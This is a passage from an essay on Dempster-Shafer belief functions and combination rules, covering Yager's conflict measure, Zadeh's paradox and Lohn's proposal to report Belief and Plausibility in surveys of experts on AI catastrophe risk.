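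Yager's "conflict" is also a poor measure of disagreement. If both experts had said 17.5%, the conflict would still have been 28.9%, almost the same as the 29% for estimates of 15% and 20%. The rule multiplies one person's chance of catastrophe by the other's chance of safety, and both are above zero even when the two people agree completely. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) calls this "auto-conflict" and proposes measuring it separately.

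The best-known paradox of Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, and *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* works through the calculation. In an AI version, two experts investigate a disaster. Both are 10% certain that it was an accident, but the first is 90% certain that misuse caused it and the second is 90% certain that a misaligned system did. Dempster's rule assigns 100% to an accident, even though both experts considered that unlikely. Yager's rule assigns 1% to an accident and the other 99% to ignorance.

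The paradox is less damaging than it looks. Each expert assigned zero to the explanation the other favoured, and if both were right to do so, only an accident remains. If each had reserved 5% for ignorance, Dempster's rule would have given an accident 17% and each of the other causes 40%. Denœux reports the view that such failures often come from describing the problem badly. But experts on AI risk sometimes give extreme answers, so an analyst would have to check for zeros before using the rule.

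### Can probability already express ignorance?

Ordinary probability can describe the die without new concepts. If q is the chance that each hidden side has a star, the probability of rolling a star is (1 + 3q)/6. This is 1/6 when q is zero and 4/6 when q is one, and these two values are Lohn's Belief and Plausibility. His estimate of 1/3 assumes that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones, so q is also 1/3. Someone who doesn't know q can give the whole range of probabilities to represent that ignorance, or use a distribution over q to state their assumptions about it.

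Lohn replies that distributions impose a structure that people can rarely justify, such as treating every value of q as equally likely. He also notes that when experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility can't always serve as lower and upper limits on a probability. Philosophers disagree about this too, and Smith (2022) argues in *Respecting evidence* that belief functions, the mathematics behind Lohn's triplets, represent degrees of belief better than sets of probabilities do.

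Someone with a single probability can update it by Bayes' rule, but someone with a range or a triplet has to choose among several updating rules. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that these rules often lead to incompatible conclusions. They can also cause "dilation", in which a range gets wider whatever the new evidence is.

Lohn acknowledges most of these difficulties, including the paradoxes. He accepts that triplets, like probabilities, try to "quantify the unknowable", and that they might be less accurate because analysts have had less practice with them. His main aim is clearer communication. As of May 2026, he had not seen anyone apply Belief and Plausibility to AI risk.

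He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. This seems worth trying even for someone who rejects both combination rules, because a survey could publish each person's answers without combining them. If sceptics and worried researchers reported similar evidence for catastrophe but very different amounts of ignorance, they could discuss what to assume where evidence is lacking instead of arguing about the evidence they share.
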